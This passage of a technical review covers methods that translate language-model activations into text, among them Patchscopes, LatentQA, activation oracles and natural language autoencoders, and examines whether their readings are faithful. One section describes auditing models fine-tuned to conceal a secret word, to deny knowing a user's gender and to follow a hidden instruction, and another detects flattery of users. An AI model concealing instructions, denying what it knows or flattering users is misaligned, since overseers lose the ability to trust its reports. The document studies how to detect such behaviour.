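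The answer depended heavily on the length, or scale, of the inserted vector. The model gave contradictory explanations when the vector was too short and generic ones when it was too long, describing "X" only as some word or phrase with a particular meaning. Both kinds were fluent, and the best scale varied between features. The researchers tried to detect failures by checking whether the state at the end of the prompt still resembled the feature. This caught many mistakes but missed some, and it also flagged explanations that were partly right.

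The wording of the prompt did matter here. One feature activated on words beginning with "Char", but when the researchers asked for its meaning, the model sometimes described a gift, apparently because of "charity". A prompt asking the model to repeat "X" four times revealed such features better.

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared self-explanations with standard labels on 100 features where a language model had classified the two as disagreeing. Under a lenient criterion, only the self-explanation was correct for 33 features and only the standard label for 9. Under a stricter criterion, which required the explanation to identify the concept itself, the counts were 20 and 21. The standard labels came from GPT-3.5, an older model given only a few examples per feature, so a better labelling system might well have done better than self-explanation.

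### Training an adapter and freezing the model

Pepper and colleagues tried to make the method less sensitive to scale. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small adapter that transforms each vector before it enters the prompt. The simplest version is

*f*(*h*) = α*h* + *b*

where α is a number and *b*, the bias, is a vector as long as *h*. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 4,097 trained numbers. The training data paired vectors with written labels. Some vectors were sparse-autoencoder features. Others came from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, with the average over all topics subtracted.

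The bias accounted for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the labels, although it is the same for every input and so carries no information about any particular activation. With *h* set to zero, the models had only the bias and no activation to describe, but they still wrote specific, confident descriptions. With an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, Llama wrote "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". With a similar adapter, Qwen 14B wrote "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire".

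Much of what the bias learns is style. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, all of its outputs at a small scale were in capitals, compared with 1.4% at the largest scale tested. The outputs matched the features best at intermediate scales, where neither the bias nor the feature dominated.

To check the labels, they had the model write short conversations that fitted each one and measured how often the feature activated. On Llama 3.3 70B, labels from the best adapter succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the untrained method and 50.0% for the labels used in training. For one feature, the training label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which succeeded 2% of the time. The untrained method's label, "a small hill or mound of earth", succeeded 0% of the time, and the adapter's label, "Event listener and callback function definitions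 in code", succeeded 100% of the time. An adapter can improve on its training labels because it learns from thousands of them, and their individual errors partly cancel out.

This test is useful because a fluent but wrong label will often fail it. However, any activation anywhere in a conversation counts as a success, so a feature that activates often could make a wrong label look good. Testing each label on a different feature would provide a shuffled baseline for how often wrong labels pass.

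### The Taboo baseline and unspoken steps

For Wikipedia topics left out of training, a search system identified the exact topic from a larger adapter's descriptions 93.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the untrained method. Pepper and colleagues then asked whether larger models are better at reading their own states or simply know more. For their "Taboo" baseline, they told the model the topic and asked it to describe the topic without naming it. They ran the same search system on these descriptions, and the table shows how often the right topic was among its first 100 results.

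| Model | From the activation | Taboo baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% | 98% |

The Taboo scores level off after 14B while the activation scores keep rising, so greater knowledge of the topics probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Pepper and colleagues treat the baseline as a ceiling, but it is also a text-only control. Reading the activation never beats it, which is unsurprising because the source prompt names the topic. The experiment shows that the adapter can recover the topic from a state, but it can't show that the state reveals anything beyond the prompt.

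A harder test used questions with an unstated step, like the elephant riddle. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model might first represent Plato. Pepper and colleagues chose 500 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without writing out reasoning. With the adapter, at least one description named the unstated person or thing for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% without it.

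Each question had roughly 6,400 chances to succeed, from ten descriptions at each of 32 layers and about 20 tokens. On questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions named the missing step, compared with 0.38% for the untrained method. A description of *The Republic* as a book by Plato would also count as naming the missing step, even if the state represented only the book. Counting how often "Plato" appears in descriptions of states from other questions would measure the chance rate, but it would not show whether the state represented Plato or only the book.

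Descriptions of later tokens are more persuasive. One question asked for the birthplace of the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. At a formatting token after the question, all ten descriptions named Pablo Neruda at each of 13 consecutive layers. The model had evidently carried information about the author or the poems well past the title, but the decoder could have recovered the title from the state and worked out the author itself.

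### Purple broccoli

Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing facts that the decoder could not supply from general knowledge. They took 1,146 nouns and found the two colours that appeared most often with each in a large sample of web text. As in the purple broccoli example, the source prompt gave each object its second most common colour, and the target prompt offered both colours. They measured how often the model chose the stated colour, averaging the results over both orders of the options.

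The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B. For each model, they picked out the nouns for which it chose the most common colour in both orders when it saw the ordinary word and no patched state. Patchscopes gave the stated colour less often on these biased items than on the rest, by 18.84% on average and by 11.84% to 28.47% in individual models. Some drop was likely because the researchers had selected these items for a strong prior, but its size shows that the prior often outweighs the activation.

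Gong and colleagues trace the prior to how often words occur together. They measured how much more often each noun appeared with its most common colour than with its second most common. Each standard deviation increase in this gap multiplied the odds of bias by 5.7 to 9.3, depending on the model. But the gap was a poor predictor of which nouns would be biased. In pairs of one biased and one unbiased noun, the biased noun had the larger gap only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. How often words occur together therefore seems to contribute to the bias without explaining most of it.

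### Correcting for the prior with BALOR

Their correction, outlined earlier, is called BALOR. It combines the logits from the patched prompt with those from the same prompt containing the plain word:

new logits = (1 + α) × patched − α × unpatched

This α has nothing to do with the adapter's α. Take these invented logits, with α = 1:

| | Green | Purple | Probability of purple |
|---|---|---|---|
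| Patched | 4 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Unpatched | 5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Corrected | 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 | 0.88 |

The patched state reduced green's lead from 4 to 1. BALOR amplifies that change, and the answer becomes purple.

With a larger α, a much smaller change can also reverse the answer. Suppose green leads by 4 without the patched state and by 3 with it. With α = 4, the new lead is

5 × 3 − 4 × 4 = −1

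Slight evidence raises the probability of purple from 0.05 to 0.73, and that evidence may have nothing to do with purple. A patched vector could be harder for the model to recognize as broccoli than the word itself, which would weaken the association with green.

BALOR raised the scores considerably. The table shows how often each model gave the stated colour on biased items with the more stable of the method's two versions. In the open question, the model had to name a colour without being given any options, after a few examples of other objects.

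| Model | Two options | Two options, BALOR | Open question | Open question, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

The more stable version improved on ordinary Patchscopes for colours at every α tested from 0.4 to 4, but was less consistent on other attributes. When Llama 2 7B answered open questions about gender, BALOR raised the score only from 34.9% to 37.7%. An instruction to use only evidence from the input raised it to 82.1%, but lowered the model's score on open colour questions. Kharlapenko and colleagues had earlier tried similar arithmetic on features, subtracting the output for an average word, and found no significant improvement.

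BALOR also requires knowing which word to put in the unpatched prompt. This is easy for a state taken from "broccoli", but there is no obvious word to use for a feature or a state that combines several words.

### What a choice between two answers can show

A prompt with two options is easy to score, but the model will usually pick one even if the state contains neither. Given the options "green" and "purple", it might still pick one for a state from "Here is a blue broccoli". The score can also hide a preference for whichever option comes first or second. Gong and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. Llama 2's 49.4% with BALOR is therefore poor evidence that it read the colour.

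The choice of test items is a bigger problem. The source prompt always states the less common colour, so a method that always picked the less likely option would score 100% without reading the activation. The open questions are harder to pass this way because the model must choose among all colours, but the right answer is still always the noun's second most common colour.

A fairer test would also include states from "Here is a green broccoli" and "Here is a broccoli". If BALOR answered "purple" for those too, its gains would come from suppressing the usual answer, but if it did so only when the source prompt mentioned purple, the colour must have come from the activation. Comparing the log-odds of "purple" across the three states would also show how far each one shifts the decoder towards "purple", even when the answer stays "green".

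## Models trained to answer questions about activations

A model that has not been trained to describe patched vectors often answers from its prior, as with the purple broccoli. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to do this. Their decoder receives activations from a target model along with a question in ordinary language, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and writes an answer. A researcher can then ask about a new property by writing a new question instead of training a new probe.

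The training data must pair activations with questions and correct answers, but nobody knows what an arbitrary activation means. Pan and colleagues got around this by choosing the text that produces the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how another language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate, along with a question and answer about that attribute. The researchers save the target's activations, and the decoder learns to produce the answer from the activations and the question. Some examples use only activations from the conversation that follows the instruction, so the decoder has to infer the attribute from its effects on later tokens.

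These answers describe the prompt rather than the target's state, so "like a pirate" would count as correct even if the target ignored the instruction. The decoder therefore learns to recover the instructions, which may differ from what the target represents.

Pan and colleagues reported that their decoder beat probing methods at uncovering hidden instructions and at extracting facts about things mentioned in the input. They could also use it to steer the target toward behaviours that the training data did not cover. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failure to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained decoder, but Li and colleagues trained a new decoder with the same code and got results consistent with the original.

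### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues kept this approach but trained on more varied data. Each activation oracle, a fine-tuned copy of its target model, learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Answer questions from the LatentQA data |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example on whether a review is positive |
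| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the words just before or after the tokens that the activations come from |

The prompt to the oracle contains the number of the layer, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation *v* to the oracle's own state *h* at the matching placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

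If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, *v* shrinks to length 10 before the addition. Pan and colleagues had replaced the state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at this layer, the size of the activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

Rescaling removes the need to tune the strength for each new vector, which was a serious problem when researchers asked models that had not been trained for the task to explain features. But it also discards the vector's length, as the V-Lens does. The same oracle can read activations from several layers, or the difference between two activations.

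Training on varied tasks helped. Karvonen and colleagues started with the LatentQA questions alone, then added classification and finally context prediction. Training on all three tasks gave the best score in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and a score within error of the best in the other two. Each addition also increased the amount of data, so they separately compared oracles trained on 400,000 examples each. The oracle that spent 60% of its examples on context prediction beat the one without context prediction on most tests, and the full million examples gave the best results overall.

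Varied training also made the results less sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how fast the weights change. On one test, an oracle trained only on LatentQA questions scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. But adding about 45,000 explained features from sparse autoencoders to the training data made oracles better at describing such features, with little or no benefit on the main tests.

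Context prediction teaches the oracle to reconstruct nearby text, which makes text inversion easier. To limit inversion, Karvonen and colleagues supplied a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples, since the oracle could often recover the text from a whole sequence and classify the text instead.

### Auditing models with secrets

In the main tests, the oracles must answer questions about things that the input text does not state. For one test, Taboo, other researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues told each model to reveal its word, saved the activations, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It had no list of words to choose from, so blind guessing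 would rarely succeed. The word must have come from the activations, because the oracle had learned only from the original Gemma, which had no secret word.

A second test used models that had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle also did better than earlier methods on this test, but guessing would be right half the time because there are only two possible answers.

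In the third test, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow a hidden instruction without revealing it. The instruction was written in base64, a standard text encoding. The oracle recovered it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method using internals. This is weaker evidence of privileged information, because anyone who could see the encoded text could decode it, and an oracle could in principle do the same through text inversion. Prompting the target, for example by having it complete a user's message that begins "The secret is", also worked better than the oracle.

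The fourth test used six models that Karvonen and colleagues had fine-tuned on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the oracle describe the difference. An agent built on GPT-5 read ten of these descriptions, questioned both models, and guessed the topic of the fine-tuning. Subtraction is a useful control for text inversion because both models receive the same request, which contains nothing about finance.

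The agent averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means it identified the topic. This matched an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. Agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse, so the descriptions helped a little. To score higher, the agent had to notice that something was wrong with the model, and only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a substantial rate.

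Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty. A summary of the work written by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, adds that an oracle may infer something from information in the target's activations, such as that a user is Irish, even if the target has not made that inference.

### The same answers from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested whether earlier evaluations could detect such errors. They used six kinds of factual question used in both the Patchscopes and LatentQA work. In one example, the target's input ends with "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the question asks for the official currency. The trained decoder received all the activations from one layer. As a control, they gave the original model the input text and the question, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

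| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The scoring favoured the methods that read activations. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the text-only model tended to write long answers. Patchscopes also got 32 attempts at each question, one for each layer the researchers patched the activation into, and a single correct attempt was enough. Its score was unstable too. When Li and colleagues ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel, its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still below the text-only score.

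The averages combine tasks with different results. With Llama, the decoder did better than the text-only model at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse at naming the countries that dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58).

Li and colleagues argue that a decoder with access to privileged information should have beaten the text-only model. But in this test the target model and the text-only model have the same knowledge, so even a perfect decoder would probably only tie. The result is a strong reason not to use these questions as evidence of faithfulness, but it isn't evidence that the decoder is unfaithful.

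### Recovering the text from activations

Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a copy of Llama to rebuild a passage from its activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. Given the activations of every token, it recovered new passages almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely the words and phrases match the original.

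From the last token's activation alone, the best score was 13. A phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 came back as one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005, which kept the structure but got the key detail, the stadium, wrong.

An ordinary Llama model then answered the factual questions from the recovered text. It averaged 0.64 when the text was recovered from all the activations, compared with 0.61 for the LatentQA decoder at the same layer. When the text was recovered from a single activation, it averaged 0.31 with the best recovery method, below the 0.38 for Patchscopes. However, the Patchscopes score came from a choice among many layers, and with one source layer and one target layer, Patchscopes averaged only 0.10.

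These scores show that recovered text is enough to do well on the questions, not that the decoder actually recovers the text first.

A trained decoder can also take its answer from the question rather than the activations. When Li and colleagues added to the question that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder gave that answer, although the activations came from the text about a New Zealand coin. When they suggested the forint less firmly, it gave the correct currency instead. Even harmless rewording lowered the decoder's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average.

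### Invented people

Li and colleagues taught the target facts that the decoder had never seen, to separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. They then gave the target only the sentence "My name is [name]" and asked the decoder about that person.

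In the first version, the facts fit stereotypes. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, they invented everything, including names, countries and sports such as "Zephyrball". The table shows accuracy for the first two versions with Llama.

| Attribute | Stereotyped, text only | Stereotyped, decoder | Shuffled, text only | Shuffled, decoder |
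|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Every method scored zero on the wholly invented facts, although the target had learned them fairly well. Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 for board games to 0.92 for music when the researchers questioned it directly.

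The results from the stereotyped version could easily mislead on their own. The decoder named 72% of the countries, twice as many as the text-only model, and the biographies had appeared only in the target's training. But after shuffling, its accuracy fell to 3%, and with Ministral it fell from 100% to 1%.

Li and colleagues also scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled target against the original stereotypes, and its answers about the country matched them 94% of the time. The target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but the decoder evidently still tended to answer "Pakistan".

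Patchscopes seemed to do better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. Repeated attempts probably explain this. If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.03 probability of success, the probability that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 0.62. Real attempts repeat each other, so the effect of extra attempts is smaller. Li and colleagues measured this effect by asking a text-only model each question as many times as Patchscopes had attempts. The model scored 0.19 on both attributes without any activations.

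### Guesses and missing facts

Li and colleagues next gave the decoder knowledge of the invented world. They made a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the decoder on 160 of them before teaching it to read activations. They tested it on a target that had learned the facts and on one that had not. The average scores over the six attributes were:

| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had not learned them |
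|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Linear probe | 0.25 | not tested |

The decoder's score did not drop when the target lacked the relevant knowledge, although it should have if the decoder had been reading that knowledge from the target. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder outputs facts it has learned itself, even when the target lacks them.

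Guessing may explain much of this. When the target had learned the facts, the researchers tested 40 people who were not in the decoder's training data, so the decoder could not have learned their facts in training. But it had learned which answers were possible. With ten equally common answers, a guess is right 10% of the time. If some answers are more common than others, guessing the most common one is right more often.

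Li and colleagues say that the decoder knows the names in the other condition. But before it learned to read activations, the decoder recalled its training facts with 66% to 97% accuracy on every attribute except country. If it were reciting those facts, one would expect much more than 27%. Whether it recites or guesses, the answers come from the decoder, but only reciting would show that it substitutes its own knowledge about a particular person.

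The probe was meant to test whether the activations contained the facts at all, but its result was inconclusive. It used only the activation at the last token of the sentence with the name, and it was trained on 160 people, or about 16 per answer, with 4,096 numbers for each person. Its 25% accuracy is above the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten answers, but some of that difference could arise if some answers were more common than others. A model may also retrieve someone's favourite food only when processing a question about food. In that case, the activation at "My name is Mohammad Aziz" might contain nothing about food for any decoder to read.

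If so, a low score does not make the decoder unfaithful. It would be unfaithful if it gave a specific answer when the activation doesn't contain one. The score of zero on invented facts is even harder to interpret, because the decoder would have to produce a word such as "Zephyrball" that it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

The decoder's answer, "Pakistan", might still be true of the activation. The target started with the same stereotypes as the decoder, and fine-tuning may have taught it to write "France" in a biography without removing the association between the name and Pakistan. To check, researchers could run the target on the same sentence before and after fine-tuning and compare the decoder's answers. Even if the association remains, a user would be wrong to take "Pakistan" as the target's own answer.

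In one experiment, Li and colleagues did find information passing from the target to the decoder. They gave a target trained on the shuffled facts a description of a person that omitted the name and ended in "Their name is". They then patched the target's state into a decoder trained only on the stereotyped facts. At the latest layers, the decoder gave part of the right name 14% of the time, compared with 0% when the target had also been trained only on the stereotyped facts. It never gave a full name. As Li and colleagues explain, the target was already about to write the first name, which the logit lens could have shown more simply. The result does suggest that a decoder can report a fact it was never trained on when the target is about to use that fact.

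### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles. The original dataset was not public, so they built their own version with guidance from Li and colleagues. They used the same sentence with a name, and the oracle learned only from the original model's activations.

| | Li and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 72 | 100 |
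| Target models | Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Decoder's training | LatentQA questions | Three tasks, about a million examples |
| Accuracy on shuffled facts | 3% to 4% | About 14% on the open models, 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 |

The first accuracy figure is for the trained decoders, averaged over the six attributes. Li and colleagues had noted that their conclusions might not extend beyond models of about 8 billion parameters, and Karvonen and colleagues included a much larger model. But the two groups also used different people, training methods and decoders, so we can't tell from the comparison which change raised the score.

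On the open models, accuracy was about 5% before oracle training and 14% after it. Part of this gain could come from learning to give short, direct answers, which Li and colleagues think also helped their decoder. An oracle can also get some answers right by guessing. Shuffling changes which people like football but keeps their number the same, so an oracle that always answered "football" would be right about every football fan. Karvonen and colleagues report that a given answer often applied to only 3 to 5 of the 100 people, so a fixed guess would usually be right 3% to 5% of the time, and more often for popular answers.

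The 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 is much harder to attribute to guessing. It is the best evidence from PersonaQA that a trained decoder can read facts that exist only in the target's weights. But oracles with less varied training did about equally well on that model, so varied training doesn't explain the result. A shuffled baseline, scoring each answer against another person's facts, would help rule out guessing. Activations from the target before fine-tuning would be an even closer control.

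Karvonen and colleagues also found that the open targets' knowledge was fragile. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. For some targets, the oracle answered the yes-or-no questions better than the target did. This fits the idea that the target learned to write the facts in certain contexts but doesn't have them available whenever the name appears. It may also explain why Taboo gave clearer evidence, since a model being asked for its secret word is more likely to represent that word than a model reading a name is to represent a favourite drink.

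### Complaints and improvements

Other researchers had less success when they tried the released oracles on reasoning by Qwen3 32B. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a judge model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers to 77 questions as vague or generic, and vague answers are hard to prove wrong. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369.

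Another test used the mismatched-context idea. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary piece of information. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions. Because the words were identical, the oracle could distinguish the versions only by using the activations. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

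This result rules out useful readings from this oracle on this task, but the activations may not have contained the information. Qwen might not have detected that the problem was incomplete, or might not have represented it at those words. If a probe could tell the two sets of activations apart, that would show that the information was present and the oracle failed to report it.

The researchers also asked the oracle why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, falling to about 5% after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited some of the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, but kept the words whose activations the oracle read the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword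 from just before those words.

The effect of the prior was clearest on questions about politically censored topics. Qwen often withholds information about events such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and an oracle built from Qwen has learned the same facts. The oracle sometimes revealed more when given no activations than when given real ones. Its training had apparently made it less likely to censor its answers, so they could not show what information the target was withholding.

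The same tests found some signal. When the researchers steered the model slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. It also predicted the preceding words much better than a text-only model did (45% against 19.5% on a measure of overlap), though context prediction trains exactly this skill.

A follow-up project tried to reduce the vagueness and false details, and released AObench, a collection of tests for oracles. AObench includes the missing-information and arithmetic problems, and tests of whether an oracle's answers change when the same words appear in a different context. The researchers replaced the LatentQA questions with questions about what a model would write next, choosing ones that were hard to answer from the text so far but might be answerable from the activations. They also trained the oracles on the target's own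 writing and gave them activations from five neighbouring layers. The new oracles were much less vague, but only slightly more accurate.

Some of the earlier failures came from how people scored the oracle. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle almost always answered "no", which made it right half the time. Researchers in a follow-up study instead ranked the examples by how strongly the oracle favored "yes" over "no". A flattering example ranked above an honest one 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. The oracle could tell the two apart, but its bias toward "no" had hidden this.

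They also tried asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On Taboo, this kept about a fifth of the cases and raised accuracy on them from 47% to 94%. Agreement is a useful filter there, but it can't detect a strong prior, because an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would also pass.

### Oracles for image generators

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) extended the method to a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its decoder, built from Llama 3.1 8B, answers questions about the final image using activations from partway through denoising. Because the two models represent things differently, a small trained network first compresses the activations from the whole image into 64 vectors that Llama can use. The training data contained 500,000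 sets of activations and about 2.5 million question-answer pairs.

Some questions concern details in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing. Others concern details the prompt leaves to the image model, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is only "capital letter a". The decoder beat three controls on both kinds of question at every step tested: one given no activations, one given activations from a different picture, and a model given the unfinished picture. Its advantage over the last control was especially large at step 6 of 28, when many details are still blurred or invisible.

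The first two controls are good evidence that the answers depend on the particular activations. They do not rule out the equivalent of text inversion, in which the decoder recovers the prompt and guesses the details the prompt leaves out. A control given only the prompt's text would measure how accurate such guesses are. Accuracy on the unstated details rose during generation, while accuracy on the stated ones stayed about the same. Guessing from a recovered prompt would not easily produce that pattern, so the decoder probably reads something about the picture itself.

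Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could guide changes to the picture. They trained the image model, through a small adapter, to produce activations for which the decoder scored a chosen answer above another, such as "pencil" above "photography" for the medium. They compared methods at similar amounts of change to the picture. Under the tightest limit on change, 41% of the pictures made with the decoder had the chosen attribute, compared with 17% for an existing method called Concept Sliders and 16% when a model given the unfinished picture replaced the decoder. Under the loosest limit, the figures were 81% with the decoder and 76% for Concept Sliders. A language model judged all the pictures, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

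In a more direct test, they used the decoder to estimate which of the image model's 1,375 components most affected an attribute, such as whether a picture looked like an oil painting or a watercolour. They then generated one version of the picture, replacing the outputs of the top-ranked components with those from the other version. Replacing the outputs of four components changed the attribute 56% of the time, compared with 33% when the four were chosen using the model that took the unfinished picture as input and 8% when they were chosen at random.

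## Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions they already know the answers to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic found a training signal that doesn't require known answers. A verbalizer describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, because its compressed code is a few paragraphs of English.

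### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to write four or five short pieces of text describing a vector, and a special token that marks where the vector belongs. The activation *h*, rescaled to a fixed length, replaces that token's usual input vector. The verbalizer then writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.

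The reconstructor receives only *z*. It keeps the target's layers up to the one that *h* came from, and a learned map turns its state at the last token into an estimate of *h*, written AR(*z*). Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

To put this error on a scale, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

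FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The FVE is

1 − 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.6

Swapping the two descriptions would raise the average error to 1 and lower the FVE to −1.

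If the descriptions were unrelated to the activations, the reconstructor could do no better than always return the average activation, which gives an FVE of 0. An FVE well above 0 therefore shows that the descriptions depend on the activations, but not that they are true.

### Where the readable English comes from

*L* does not reward text that a person can understand. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers prevented this with a warm start before the main training.

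For the warm start, texts were cut off at random points, and the target's activation was recorded at the last token of each piece. Claude Opus 4.5 was given the same pieces and asked to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. One piece, about a Korean royal court, broke off in the middle of the name "Joseon", and Opus 4.5 listed the need to finish the name. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4.

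Opus 4.5 worked from the text without access to the activations, so the verbalizer begins by imitating one model's guesses about what another represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions led Opus 4.5 toward such guesses and introduced unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The main training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions with lower reconstruction error earn higher rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A further term penalizes the verbalizer when its word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, which the researchers found keeps the text fluent.

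The penalty also gives the prior a precise role. A standard result in reinforcement learning describes what ideal training would produce with a fixed reconstructor. For any two descriptions of the same activation,

final log-odds = warm-start log-odds + (difference in reward) / β

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the sum of prior and evidence in the purple broccoli example. If a description that names a particular Korean king and one that mentions only the dynasty lead to equally good reconstructions, the difference in reward is zero and the verbalizer keeps whatever preference the warm start gave it. One would expect invented details to survive training wherever they cost little in reconstruction.

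By the end of training, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the three models tested. The researchers also released NLAs for open models, and the one for Qwen2.5 7B, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, reaches an FVE of 0.752 on its training data.

### An independent version

Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), with Qwen3 8B as the target model. The warm start used about 50,000 examples like those used to train activation oracles, instead of another model's summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions based on how closely the direction of the rebuilt vector matched that of the original.

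Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions and compared each reconstruction with all 1,000 originals. The correct original was the closest match 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time, while random guessing would pick it 0.1% of the time. This is a demanding form of the mismatched-activation control, and it leaves little doubt that the descriptions depend on the activations.

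Chalnev nevertheless takes the result mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. In a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. This description would mislead a reader about the names and objects, but it is probably enough to find the right activation among 1,000, since few of the other texts would involve a girl giving away countable things.

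The descriptions also lose much of the information in the activations. Chalnev had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions about a text from the description of its last token's activation, and compared the answers with those of linear probes on the same activations.

| Property of the text | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
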